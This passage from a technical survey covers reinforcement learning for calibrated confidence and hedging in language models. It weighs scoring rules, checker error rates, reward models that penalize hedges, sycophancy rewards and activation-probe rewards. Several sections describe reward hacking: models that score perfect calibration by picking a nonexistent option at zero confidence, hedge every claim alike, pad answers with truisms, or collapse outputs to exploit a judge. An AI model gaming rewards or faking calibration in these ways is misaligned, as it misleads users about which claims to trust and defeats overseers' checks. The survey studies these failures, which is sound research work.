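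Separate confidences can also contradict each other. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, the trained model describes *Daubert*, a US Supreme Court case about scientific evidence. It gives 8 out of 10 to the claim that the ruling made a panel of scientific advisors responsible for evaluating expert evidence. Three sentences later, it gives 10 out of 10 to the claim that the trial judge is the gatekeeper. The second claim is correct and nearly rules out the first, but the reward does not compare them.

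The model makes some use of earlier sentences. Its context normally includes the confidences it has already assigned when it chooses the next one. When Zhang and colleagues hid those numbers, the GRPO model's rank correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.43 and its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.04. They suggest that the earlier numbers serve as a reference point and help the model focus on the current sentence. But the numbers were always present in training, so the unfamiliar format may account for some of the drop.

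### Using confidence to decide what to say

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo and colleagues keep the confidence inside the model's reasoning, which the reader of the answer doesn't see. The model learns from examples, not from a reward, to mark its reasoning steps as reliable or unreliable and to base its answer mainly on the reliable ones. Smaller models then train further on their own outputs, learning to match a larger model's probabilities for each next word.

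On five sets of questions, training on the examples alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's average VeriScore F1 from 61.5 to 71.8, nearly four points more than either of the factuality rewards compared earlier. Qwen 3 8B rose from 65.6 to 69.1, and then to 70.6 after the further round. The rewritten answers and the reliability marks both contributed. Llama averaged 67.8 when trained on the rewritten answers without the marks, and 65.0 when trained on its original answers with the marks.

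Luo and colleagues also tested whether the marks control the answer by flipping some of them at random before the model wrote its answer. Changing "unreliable" to "reliable" made the answers longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. So the model acts on the marks, which isn't guaranteed when a model states a confidence before answering.

After training, the Qwen models wrote answers 56% to 63% shorter. Luo and colleagues say the answers stay as informative, but F1 stops counting true claims once an answer has as many as the benchmark expects, so it can miss some of the information lost. Two marks can also express only one threshold. A step just above it and one that is almost certain get the same mark, and the reader sees neither.

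### From numbers to words

A string of numbers makes a paragraph awkward to read, so several systems convert the confidences into ordinary hedges afterwards. The rewriting method of Yeh and colleagues, retrieval-augmented linguistic calibration, uses no reinforcement learning. It corrects its estimate μ of how confident an answer sounds with

$$\mu' = \sigma(w \cdot \mathrm{logit}(\mu) + b)$$

Here logit(μ) is the logarithm of the odds μ/(1 − μ), and σ turns the result back into a probability. The method fits w and b to past answers. For example, if w = 0.5 and b = 0, an answer that sounds 90% sure has odds of 9 to 1. These become 3 to 1, so its target is 75%.

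The system then finds the 30 phrases in its list whose average readings are closest to the target, and gives the editing model the five of those whose spread of readings fits best. In a comparison where the editor received the target distribution but no phrases, its hedges followed the targets much less closely.

The correction also carries over to other kinds of questions. Yeh and colleagues fitted it on one of three question sets and applied it to the other two. When they based the confidence on agreement between 20 sampled answers, the calibration error of the rewritten text fell by 30% to 62%. However, the method works on whole short answers. A long answer needs a separate confidence for each sentence or claim before the rewriting starts. Training with a reward is one way to get these confidences.

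### Rewarding faithfulness instead of truth

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) at Yale and Google Research combine the two steps. They train a model to put a confidence on each sentence, and a second model then turns the numbers into hedges. The training mainly rewards faithfulness, measured by how closely the confidence matches the model's consistency across repeated answers. Smaller parts of the reward cover accuracy, calibration against the truth, and format.

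Their method, RLMF, adds a second self-assessment. After writing an answer, the model predicts what share of its confidences are faithful. If F is the actual share and F̂ the prediction, then

$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2$$

When an answer is more faithful than the average for its prompt, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. Suppose eight of ten confidences are close to the model's consistency. A prediction of 80% for that share gives Z = 1, which doubles the faithfulness part. A prediction of 30% gives Z = 0.75, which multiplies it by 1.75. Answers with below-average faithfulness get no such factor, so a good prediction can't make up for low faithfulness.

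Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested on ten datasets. The faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and is a refined version of the one Yona and colleagues used. "Ordinary RL" is the same training without the factor.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score of internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| | Ordinary RL | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
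| | RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen 3 8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| | Ordinary RL | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| | RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

RLMF made both models much more faithful, including on mathematics and other tasks unlike the training questions. For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to improve faithfulness. Ordinary training raised Qwen's score on PopQA from 0.53 to 0.75 but didn't help on most of the other datasets.

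Converting the confidences into words did little harm to the scores, which were 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. The rewriting model receives the answer, a choice of hedges for each sentence, and details such as the intended audience, so a developer can change the style without retraining. Human judges preferred the results to those of an earlier fine-tuning method in at least 95% of comparisons on variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context. The study didn't test whether the hedges helped anyone tell true claims from false ones.

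Faithful hedges expose invented details that change from one answer to the next, but not errors that the model repeats every time. The last column of the table shows how much this can matter by comparing the models' consistency, rather than their stated confidence, with the truth. Llama scored 0.26 after RLMF, but a model with the same accuracy that gave every answer a confidence of 41% would have scored a slightly better 0.24. Llama's hedges matched its consistency well, but its consistency was a poor guide to the truth. Qwen scored 0.19, better than the 0.25 for a constant confidence, so its hedges do give readers some help in judging which claims to trust. Liu and colleagues warn that faithful hedges don't replace checking the facts.

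## What errors in the reward model do to the hedges

The scoring rules described so far compare a stated confidence with a checker's verdict, and checkers make mistakes. Tan and colleagues pointed out that a model trained on those verdicts learns how likely the checker is to accept a claim, which can be far from how likely the claim is to be true. A short derivation, worked out for this report rather than taken from a published paper, gives the size of the difference.

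### Calibrated to the checker

Suppose a claim has probability p of being true, and the checker accepts true claims at a rate s and false ones at a rate f. The probability q that it accepts this claim is

$$q = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

The outcome that a proper scoring rule scores is now the checker's acceptance, so the best stated confidence is q and not p.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports error rates for two checkers of mathematics answers. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. The other, a language model, rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The table gives the best stated confidence under these two checkers and two hypothetical ones.

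| Reliability of the claim | s = 0.8, f = 0.2 | Rule-based checker | Language model as checker | Shared myth, s = f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

The first checker makes the model underconfident in its reliable claims and overconfident in its unreliable ones. The rule-based checker makes it underconfident throughout. The language-model checker is lenient, which inflates confidence most for the least reliable claims, so a claim that is true one time in ten gets a confidence of 39%. In the last column, the checker accepts 90% of claims on some subject whether or not they are true, perhaps because the web pages it consults contain the same myth as the model's training text. The model should then give all of these claims 90% confidence, so its hedges don't help the reader distinguish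 reliable claims from unreliable ones.

A checker can do this damage even when it estimates a model's overall accuracy correctly. If half of a model's claims are true, the first checker, which accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, accepts 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of them, which is exactly the model's accuracy. So although the automated FActScore estimates a model's overall score with little error, this doesn't guarantee that hedges trained on its judgments of individual claims will be accurate.

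If s and f are the same for every claim and s is larger than f, q rises with p, so the hedges still rank claims by reliability. But s and f usually vary by subject. VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported when the search is inconclusive, which lowers s for obscure subjects. Suppose s is 0.95 for well-documented claims and 0.5 for obscure ones, with f at 0.05 for both. A well-documented claim with a reliability of 0.7 then gets a confidence of 0.68, while an obscure one with a reliability of 0.9 gets 0.46, so the reader trusts the less reliable claim more.

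Errors also move the thresholds for abstaining. With a penalty of t/(1−t) for a rejected answer, the model should answer when q is above t, which means when

$$p > \frac{t-f}{s-f}$$

Under the first checker, a 75% threshold becomes a 92% threshold. At a 90% threshold, the model makes no claims at all, because the checker has only an 80% chance of accepting even a claim that is certainly true.

Random errors do much less harm when the reward is only for correctness. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the group, which removes f and leaves the signal multiplied by s − f. Right answers still score highest, so the main effect is slower learning. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test with the reward flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without the flips, though Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%. Flipping 40% of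 the rewards gives s = 0.6 and f = 0.4, so a model rewarded for its confidence should only state confidences between 40% and 60%. Noise that lowers accuracy by about four points could therefore remove most of the information in the hedges.

That is a prediction, and nobody seems to have tested it by varying a checker's error rate and measuring stated confidence. The experiments Gupta and Joshi tabulate measure accuracy or reward. A small experiment could test the prediction by flipping a known share of the labels while training with correctness plus the Brier score, then checking whether the stated confidences match q.

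### Errors that grow during training

The derivation treats s and f as fixed, but both can change as training changes the text that the checker judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker without reference answers that rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. It also rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A model trained on such verdicts would learn to express too little confidence in its right answers to hard problems and, as it improved, more confidence in its wrong answers.

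Errors in the reward model can also change which claims the policy makes. Under correctness plus the Brier score, a claim stated with the best confidence earns q² on average, where q is the probability that the checker marks it correct. A claim that the model is 60% sure of earns 0.56² = 0.31 under the first checker, while the shared myth earns 0.9² = 0.81. If the model can choose between them, it gets more reward by stating the myth and dropping the other claim.

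The general problem is over-optimization, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure stalls or falls. In a controlled arithmetic test, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced the model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the same kind of error occurred only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. In another run, the judge tended to accept stock openings, and 94% of the model's outputs came to contain only the words "Thought Process:".

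A KL penalty slows this down. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If the reward model overrates the unhedged version of a sentence by 0.2 relative to the hedged one, training multiplies the odds of the unhedged version by exp(0.2/β), which is 7.4 for β = 0.1 and 1.6 for β = 0.4. The higher penalty reduces the effect of this error, but it equally reduces the effect of a correct 0.2 advantage for a good hedge.

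### Reward models on unfamiliar subjects

Obscure subjects are the weak point of a reward model that doesn't look anything up. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an account of what any fine-tuned model does there. It can fit the familiar training examples because pretraining left it with useful links between questions and answers. For the unfamiliar ones it has no such links, and the best it can do is learn what their answers have in common. In effect it learns the single distribution of answers P that gives the lowest total loss over all of them:

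$$P_{\text{default}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}_i(P)$$

This default doesn't depend on the question. Kang and colleagues call it a "hedged prediction", in the sense of hedging one's bets, although the text may contain no hedge. When the model is later given an unfamiliar question, it falls back on the same default. After ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, that default is the kind of confident guess Schulman described.

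They tested the account with Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. In one version of the training data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, and in another they were split between two. As the test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first version approached an even spread over the four letters, and those of the model trained on the second approached a split between the two.

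They then used reinforcement learning and added a fifth option for abstaining. The reward was 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining received −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A random guess among the four answers averages (2 − 3 × 3)/4 = −1.75, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. On unfamiliar questions, the model that received −3 for abstaining increasingly guessed, while the one that received 0 increasingly abstained.

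Reward models also have default predictions for unfamiliar text. A revised version of *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* trained reward models to predict whether an answer is right. Their predictions for unfamiliar text drifted towards 1 when all the unfamiliar training examples were right answers, and towards 0 when all were wrong.

Ordinary training data can produce the first kind of default. Its writers often have knowledge that the reward model lacks, so the data includes true statements that the model cannot verify. The reward model therefore learns that unfamiliar statements tend to deserve high scores. If it has no information about Yinghui Yu, it may reward a biography that wrongly describes Yu as an American mathematician.

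Kang and colleagues argue that overrating unfamiliar claims is worse than underrating them. Their reward is 2 for each true claim, −3 for each false one, and 0 for each one the model omits. If the reward model overrates invented claims, the policy gets more reward for inventing a claim than for omitting it. If the reward model underrates unfamiliar claims, the policy omits some true details but still isn't rewarded for inventing claims.

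They call a reward model that errs on the low side conservative, and they train one in four steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model on the task.
2. Have it write answers.
3. Label the answers with FActScore.
4. Train the reward model on those labels, starting from the same base model.

The language model that writes the answers and the reward model have the same gaps in knowledge, so the answers on unfamiliar subjects are mostly false, and the reward model learns to give text on those subjects low scores. The comparison is a standard reward model trained on answers that GPT-3.5 wrote to the same prompts. The table shows the average share of true claims after training with PPO.

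| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Standard reward model | Conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, first version | 47% | 50% | 59% |
| Biographies, revised version | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Film and book plots, both versions | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The policy trained with the conservative reward model made about as many true claims as the one trained with the standard reward model, and far fewer false ones. For example, when asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the fine-tuned model invented a town and gave the characters names. After training with the conservative reward, it wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine.

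The comparison between the standard and conservative reward models has two weaknesses. FActScore both supplied the training labels and graded the results. Also, the standard model was trained on GPT-3.5's prose, while the conservative one was trained on text much like the policy's own, so some of the conservative model's advantage may come from that match rather than from its low scores on unfamiliar claims.

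Later work on code supports the asymmetry. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment with two noisy checkers that had the same s − f of 0.3. The trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongly rejected programs, 14.6 when most were wrongly accepted programs, and 20.8 when there were no errors.

The argument for conservatism is weaker for a model that hedges, because it applies to models that can only state a claim or leave it out. If a conservative checker accepts half of the true claims on obscure subjects and none of the false ones, a model earns the most reward by expressing a confidence of 0.4 in a claim with a reliability of 0.8. Understating confidence may be a better mistake than overstating it in a medical assistant, but the hedge is still miscalibrated, and Kang and colleagues measured only whether the claims were true.

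### Scorers that mark down the hedge itself

So far the verdict has depended on the claim and not on its wording. Many reward models and judges break that assumption.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of better and worse responses from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and added a random confidence score to the end of each response. When the same response appeared once with a high score (7 to 10) and once with a low one (0 to 3), the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even if the response was the worse of its pair. They also compared language models before and after training on human preferences, and found that the trained versions mostly gave confidence scores near the top of the scale.

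In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found the same bias two years later in all five reward models they tested, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. All five scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged wrong one. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

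*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes earlier work in which reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave hedged ones negative rewards. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found the same order when language models were given a question and a reference answer and judged answers in plain, emphatic or hedged wording. The table shows how often two judges accepted GPT-4's answers.

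| Judge | Wording | Right answers accepted (s) | Wrong answers accepted (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Plain | 95.0% | 53.2% |
| | Hedged | 47.8% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | Plain | 94.8% | 32.1% |
| | Hedged | 91.8% | 23.8% |

The small judge rejected half of the right answers when they were hedged, even though it was given the correct answer. The larger judge was much more consistent. Human judges assessed correctness and ignored the hedges.

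A judge with these rates would weaken or reverse the incentive to hedge, even if the reward were otherwise sound. Suppose a claim is 60% likely to be true and the reward is correctness plus the Brier score. With a perfect checker, stating the claim at 60% confidence averages 0.36, and stating it flatly at 100% averages 0.20. With the small judge, the best hedged version averages 0.11 and the flat version 0.57, so the model should never hedge this claim. With the large judge, the averages are 0.42 and 0.39, so the model has almost no reason to hedge.

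There is less evidence on newer judges. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had language models grade job interviews with equivalent answers in a confident or a hedged style, and the models consistently favored the confident style. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are still highly susceptible to several of the 12 biases it measured, but this is only weak evidence of a bias against hedges in particular.

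A biased reward model doesn't always produce an overconfident policy. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with one of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had found to penalize hedges. With that reward alone, the policy's stated confidence stayed where it was. Then they added a penalty for length, a common remedy for reward models that favor long answers:

$$R' = R - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

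With λ at 4 or 8, the answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident. Its accuracy fell on TriviaQA and didn't change on multiple-choice questions. Lamparth and colleagues explain this as optimization pressure moving from one flaw of the reward to another. The length of hedges may also contribute, since a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points at λ = 8. In either case, a developer who corrects one bias has to check stated confidence again on text from the newly trained policy. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than shifted.

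### Taking the hedge out of the verdict

The simplest protection is to hide the hedge from the checker. This is easy for methods that attach a number to each claim, but a reward model that grades whole answers needs some other correction.

Leng and colleagues propose two. The first fine-tunes the reward model on copies of responses with high and low confidence scores, so that it prefers high confidence on the better response of a pair and low confidence on the worse one. The second leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the answer, obtains a reward r̂ for what remains, and compares this with a running average m of recent rewards:

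$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - m)(c - 0.5)$$

Here c is the stated confidence and w is 2. If the model states 90% confidence, an answer that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8, and one that scores 1 point below average loses 0.8. On six sets of questions, both methods gave lower expected calibration error (ECE) than ordinary PPO at similar accuracy. On GSM8K, the first method lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

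Neither correction rewards the right amount of confidence, though. The formula is linear in c, so the reward is highest at 100% confidence for an answer whose expected score is above average, and at 0% for any other. The first method likewise teaches only whether high confidence should score above or below low confidence. And because neither method uses an answer key, both judge answers by the reward model's scores and inherit its other errors.

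Fein and colleagues intervene inside the reward model. They average its internal activations over hedged answers and over plain ones, take the difference as a direction p̂ that represents hedging, and remove that direction from each activation h before the model computes its reward:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(\hat p^{\top} h)\,\hat p$$

This reduced the penalty on hedges in all five reward models. Afterwards, each of them favored plain wording on questions where it ranked the answers correctly and hedged wording where it didn't. Their accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

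The strength α has to be chosen carefully. Fein and colleagues also checked which of three confidence labels (low, medium or high) a reward model scored highest for each answer, and measured how well that label correlated with the answer being right. Removing the direction fully raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, presumably because the direction also carried useful information about confidence. They didn't train a policy with the corrected rewards, so the effect on a model's hedges is unknown.

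### Rewarding agreement with the user

The same method failed against sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user whether or not the user is right. Even on questions they could answer correctly, the five reward models preferred a wrong answer suggested by the user 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also removed agreement with users who were right.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with the user amounts to checking its claims against the user's beliefs. By the derivation above, a proper scoring rule would then teach the model to state the probability that the user agrees. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether a cruder reward damages calibration. Sahoo trained Qwen 3 8B with GRPO for 750 steps. On each training prompt, the model earned 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging,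 plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. Sahoo then used 1,000 MMLU questions to compare the trained model with the original and with a copy fine-tuned on correct trivia answers.

| Model | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 | 55.6% | 0.060 |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 | 53.9% | 0.037 |
| Trained to agree | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 | 54.9% | 0.042 |

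Despite the title, calibration did not collapse, and the differences in ECE are well within chance (p = 0.38 against the original model and 0.41 against the other copy). The last column shows the error after a statistical correction fitted to 200 of the questions. Sahoo takes the gap between 0.042 and 0.037 in that column as a sign of lasting damage from sycophancy, but the original model had a higher error than both, at 0.060.

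The study is also a weak test of what such a reward does to hedges. Sahoo measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the four answer letters, while the reward acted on wording in free text. A model could start writing "definitely" in every sentence without those probabilities changing. The training was also short and used a single model, which had not adopted the planted answer on two of three prompts in a check before training. The result therefore doesn't show whether longer or stronger training would harm calibration.

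### Better checkers and known error rates

Better evidence reduces the checker's errors by raising s and lowering f. How much it helps depends on why the checker fails. Search results help with an obscure date, but they increase errors if the top results repeat a myth. A more capable checker can help a good deal. In one coding experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, training with a 4-billion-parameter checker stalled at a reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter one. Adding judges of similar ability helps less because their errors overlap. Nine leading judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

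A developer who can't remove the errors can measure them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each verdict v, which is 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected, with

$$\hat y = \frac{v - f}{s - f}$$

On average, ŷ equals 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. They use it to train models to answer mathematics problems correctly, where it recovers most of the accuracy lost to noise. It should also correct the hedges, although they don't test this. If ŷ replaces the outcome in the Brier score, the expected reward is −(c − p)² minus a term that doesn't depend on c, so it is again highest when c = p. With s = 0.8 and f = 0.2, an accepted claim counts as 1.33 and a rejected one as −0.33. Another option is to train the model on the raw verdicts and convert its confidences afterwards with the same formula,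 which turns 77% back into 95%.

The estimates of s and f needn't be perfect. If the developer believes that s is 0.9 and f is 0.1 when they are really 0.8 and 0.2, claims with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.1 end up at 0.84 and 0.20. These values are still closer to the true reliabilities than the 0.77 and 0.26 the claims would get without correction. Cai and colleagues estimate how often their rule-based checker rejects right answers by sending a random sample of its rejections to a second model. For factual claims, developers could estimate s and f by having people check random samples of accepted and rejected claims.

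Dividing by s − f makes each verdict noisier, by a factor of two for the language-model checker in the first table, so training needs more samples. The correction also uses a single pair of rates, averaged over all claims. If the checker is good on geography but accepts every myth about the brain, the average correction is wrong for both. Separate rates for each subject would fix the correction for geography, but not for the myths, where s equals f and the correction would divide by zero.

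### Rewards read from the model's activations

A reward can also come from a probe that reads a model's activations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire AI trained such probes on a frozen copy of Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 2.5 Pro first labeled claims in Gemma's long answers using web search. One probe finds claims in a text, and another predicts whether a claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim as false, the policy has to maintain, correct or retract it. Two more probes estimate how likely the correction or retraction is to succeed, and the reward is their estimate multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance.

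The probes were well calibrated on held-out data. Prasad and colleagues estimate that the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with roughly $344,000 using Gemini with search throughout.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but the trained policy alone, without the monitoring probes, made only 10% fewer. Inserting corrections and retractions while the model was still writing made the rest of the answer more careful, which added another 35 points, and the false claims that the insertions repaired added 13. Even without training, the same monitoring reduced false claims by about 31%. Training barely changed the number of claims per answer, from 63.6 to 63.4 without the insertions, so the policy's reduction didn't come from saying less.

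The probes caught 56% of the policy's false claims, and about 15% of the claims they flagged were true. Of the false claims they caught, the policy corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest.

A retraction shows that a claim is doubtful, but not how doubtful. A calibrated probe could help train the model to express the degree of doubt. If the probe's probability replaced the checker's verdict in the Brier score, each claim would get a graded target instead of a pass or fail, and the best stated confidence would be the probe's average probability for claims of that kind. Prasad and colleagues didn't try this.

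Training against a probe can also teach the policy to fool it. The probe reads the frozen copy's activations, so the policy can't fool it simply by rearranging its own. Over 360 steps the model seems to have learned the intended behavior, though Prasad and colleagues say that longer training might change this. The probes' labels are a more basic limit, since a probe trained to match Gemini's verdicts also learns Gemini's mistakes, and the same Gemini pipeline graded the final results.

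As an extension, they suggest sending a claim to a slower, more compute-intensive checker whenever the probe is unsure. This would catch many of the probe's errors with little extra compute, but it would miss a myth that the probe confidently rates as true, because that claim would never reach the second checker.

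## How a model can look calibrated without being so

Even with a perfect checker, a model's hedges could fail to reflect how reliable its claims are. The training program calculates the reward from the model's text and the checker's verdicts, with no record of why the model wrote "probably". Training makes high-reward text more common however the model arrives at it, so it tends to favor the easiest way to earn reward. Adding cautious wording is easier than working out which claims are shaky, so if cautious wording earns reward in itself, the model will learn to hedge without judging which claims need it.

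### Testing the argument

Most of the rewards covered so far depend only on text and verdicts. Suppose two models write that a man was "probably born in 1955", one because it has weak evidence for the year and the other because it puts "probably" before every date. Both earn the same reward for that sentence. But if the reward scores how well each hedge fits, the second model loses reward for also hedging dates it knows well, so the two habits earn different rewards over many answers.

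Judgment may also be easier than the argument assumes. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes questions on which models' stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, while simple probes of the same models' activations reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. In such cases the network already contains some information about which answers are right, and training only has to teach the model to express it.

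Whether training finds the cheapest text depends on what the model already writes, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, worked this out for stated confidence. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model states confidence cᵢ, and ηᵢ the internal score that determines πᵢ. If uᵢ is the expected reward for stating cᵢ and J is the average over all the confidences the model might state, training pushes ηᵢ up or down at the rate

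$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose an answer is 60% likely to be right and the model only ever states 60% or 95% confidence. Under a Brier score reward, stating 60% gets the higher reward on average. If the model already states 60% half the time, the expected gradient towards stating it is 0.031. If it states 60% one time in fifty, the gradient is 0.0024, about 13 times smaller. A model that usually states 95% can therefore keep doing so even though the reward favours 60%.

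If a model can score well on calibration without answering correctly, training can quickly teach it to do so. Damani and colleagues rewarded a model for correctness plus the log score of its confidence on a toy task in which it had to choose one of several options. The model soon chose an option that didn't exist, with confidence 0, on nearly every attempt. Its expected calibration error (ECE) and Brier score were both 0.00, the best possible, but its accuracy was 0. With the Brier score in the reward instead of the log score, accuracy was 34.4% and ECE was 0.02. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a log term in a single combined reward also often leads to refusals with very low confidence. Scoring the confidence separately from the answer avoided this.

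Under a proper scoring rule with correct labels, cautious wording doesn't earn reward in itself. If readers take "probably" to mean 70%, using it for a claim that is 95% likely to be true lowers the expected Brier reward by 0.25² ≈ 0.06, compared with wording that conveys the claim's actual probability. For a claim that is 20% likely, the reduction is 0.5² = 0.25. A model that hedges every claim equally therefore earns less reward than one that hedges each claim according to its reliability.

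That objection is sound, but it covers only the questions used in training, and only where their labels are correct. If the checker accepts a popular myth, it rewards the model for stating the myth confidently. Training also never rewards or penalizes answers to questions outside the training set. A model could learn to state capitals confidently and hedge on birthdays, score well in training, and still have learned nothing about how reliable its claims about chemistry are.

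### What empty hedging looks like

The simplest way for a model to look calibrated is to give every claim the same confidence. If that confidence equals the model's overall accuracy, the ECE is zero, as for Model A, which gave every claim 60%. A proper reward doesn't favor this, but training can get stuck there. Wang and colleagues sampled answers to mathematics problems from three open models and found that fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 50%. Right and wrong answers alike were clustered near the top of the scale. They then trained one of the models, Qwen 3 8B, with Damani and colleagues' reward, which combines correctness with the Brier score. The ECE fell, but the AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its answers among a few commonly used confidence values until its average confidence matched its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500,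 but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

A model's stated confidence can also get stuck too low. In some of Tan and colleagues' runs, the average confidence of Qwen 2.5 3B settled near 10% for hundreds of steps while its accuracy kept improving. They think that the model treated the scale of 0 to 100 as 0 to 10, so that "10" meant certainty, and that the reward reinforced the mistake. The Brier score could reinforce it, because a model that is right 40% of the time loses an average of 0.09 by stating 10% instead of 40%, but 0.36 by stating 100%. This can't fully explain the low confidence, though, because the same thing happened under the reward for correctness alone, which ignores the stated number.

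To remedy this, Wang and colleagues add a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the share of right answers to that question and the answer's own grade, 1 or 0. If 30 of the 50 are right, each right answer gets 80% and each wrong one 30%, so the average over all 50 is still 60%. The model then trains on equal numbers of answers at each target, so that it learns to use the whole scale, but it imitates the reasoning only in right answers. Across 16 benchmarks, starting from this model improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers for five reinforcement learning methods, with similar accuracy.

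Padding with safe claims is harder to notice. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to ten claims, of which six are true. Its ECE is 0.35. If it adds thirty truisms at the same confidence, 36 of its 40 claims are true and the ECE falls to 0.05, although the first ten claims are as badly hedged as before. Any reward that averages over claims encourages padding, even one built on a proper scoring rule. Under the Brier score, a claim that is 60% likely to be true and stated with 60% confidence has an expected penalty of 0.24. Adding one truism stated with full confidence halves the average to 0.12.

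Chen and colleagues' model padded its answers in this way when their reward counted detail but not relevance. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, warns that a plain penalty for hallucinations can lead to reward hacking in long answers. Its reward represents claims by their meaning and weights them so that redundant claims count less. That should help against repetition, but not against padding with thirty different truisms, because they aren't redundant.

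Most users will have seen this problem in the form of stock phrases. A health chatbot that ends every answer with advice to see a doctor doesn't help the reader tell which answers to doubt. Grading by checklist rewards this habit if the checklist asks for a disclaimer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared checklist scores with fact checks for answers to 200 health questions, generated by 11 checkpoints saved during training. Answers that scored higher on the disclaimer items contained slightly more claims (a correlation of 0.13) and slightly more false ones (0.06). Useful disclaimers would be more common in answers with a higher error rate, but the correlation between disclaimer scores and error rate was only 0.02.

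A model can raise its score by hedging every claim if the scorer doesn't penalize hedged errors, and some factuality checkers may not. A model can also name several answers at once to raise the chance that one is right. *CoRe* (2026), a paper on rewriting search queries for a video service, describes a pilot model that learned to append clauses naming several things the user might have meant. The scorer had a mild bias towards word overlap, and the longer queries shared more words with the videos people had clicked.

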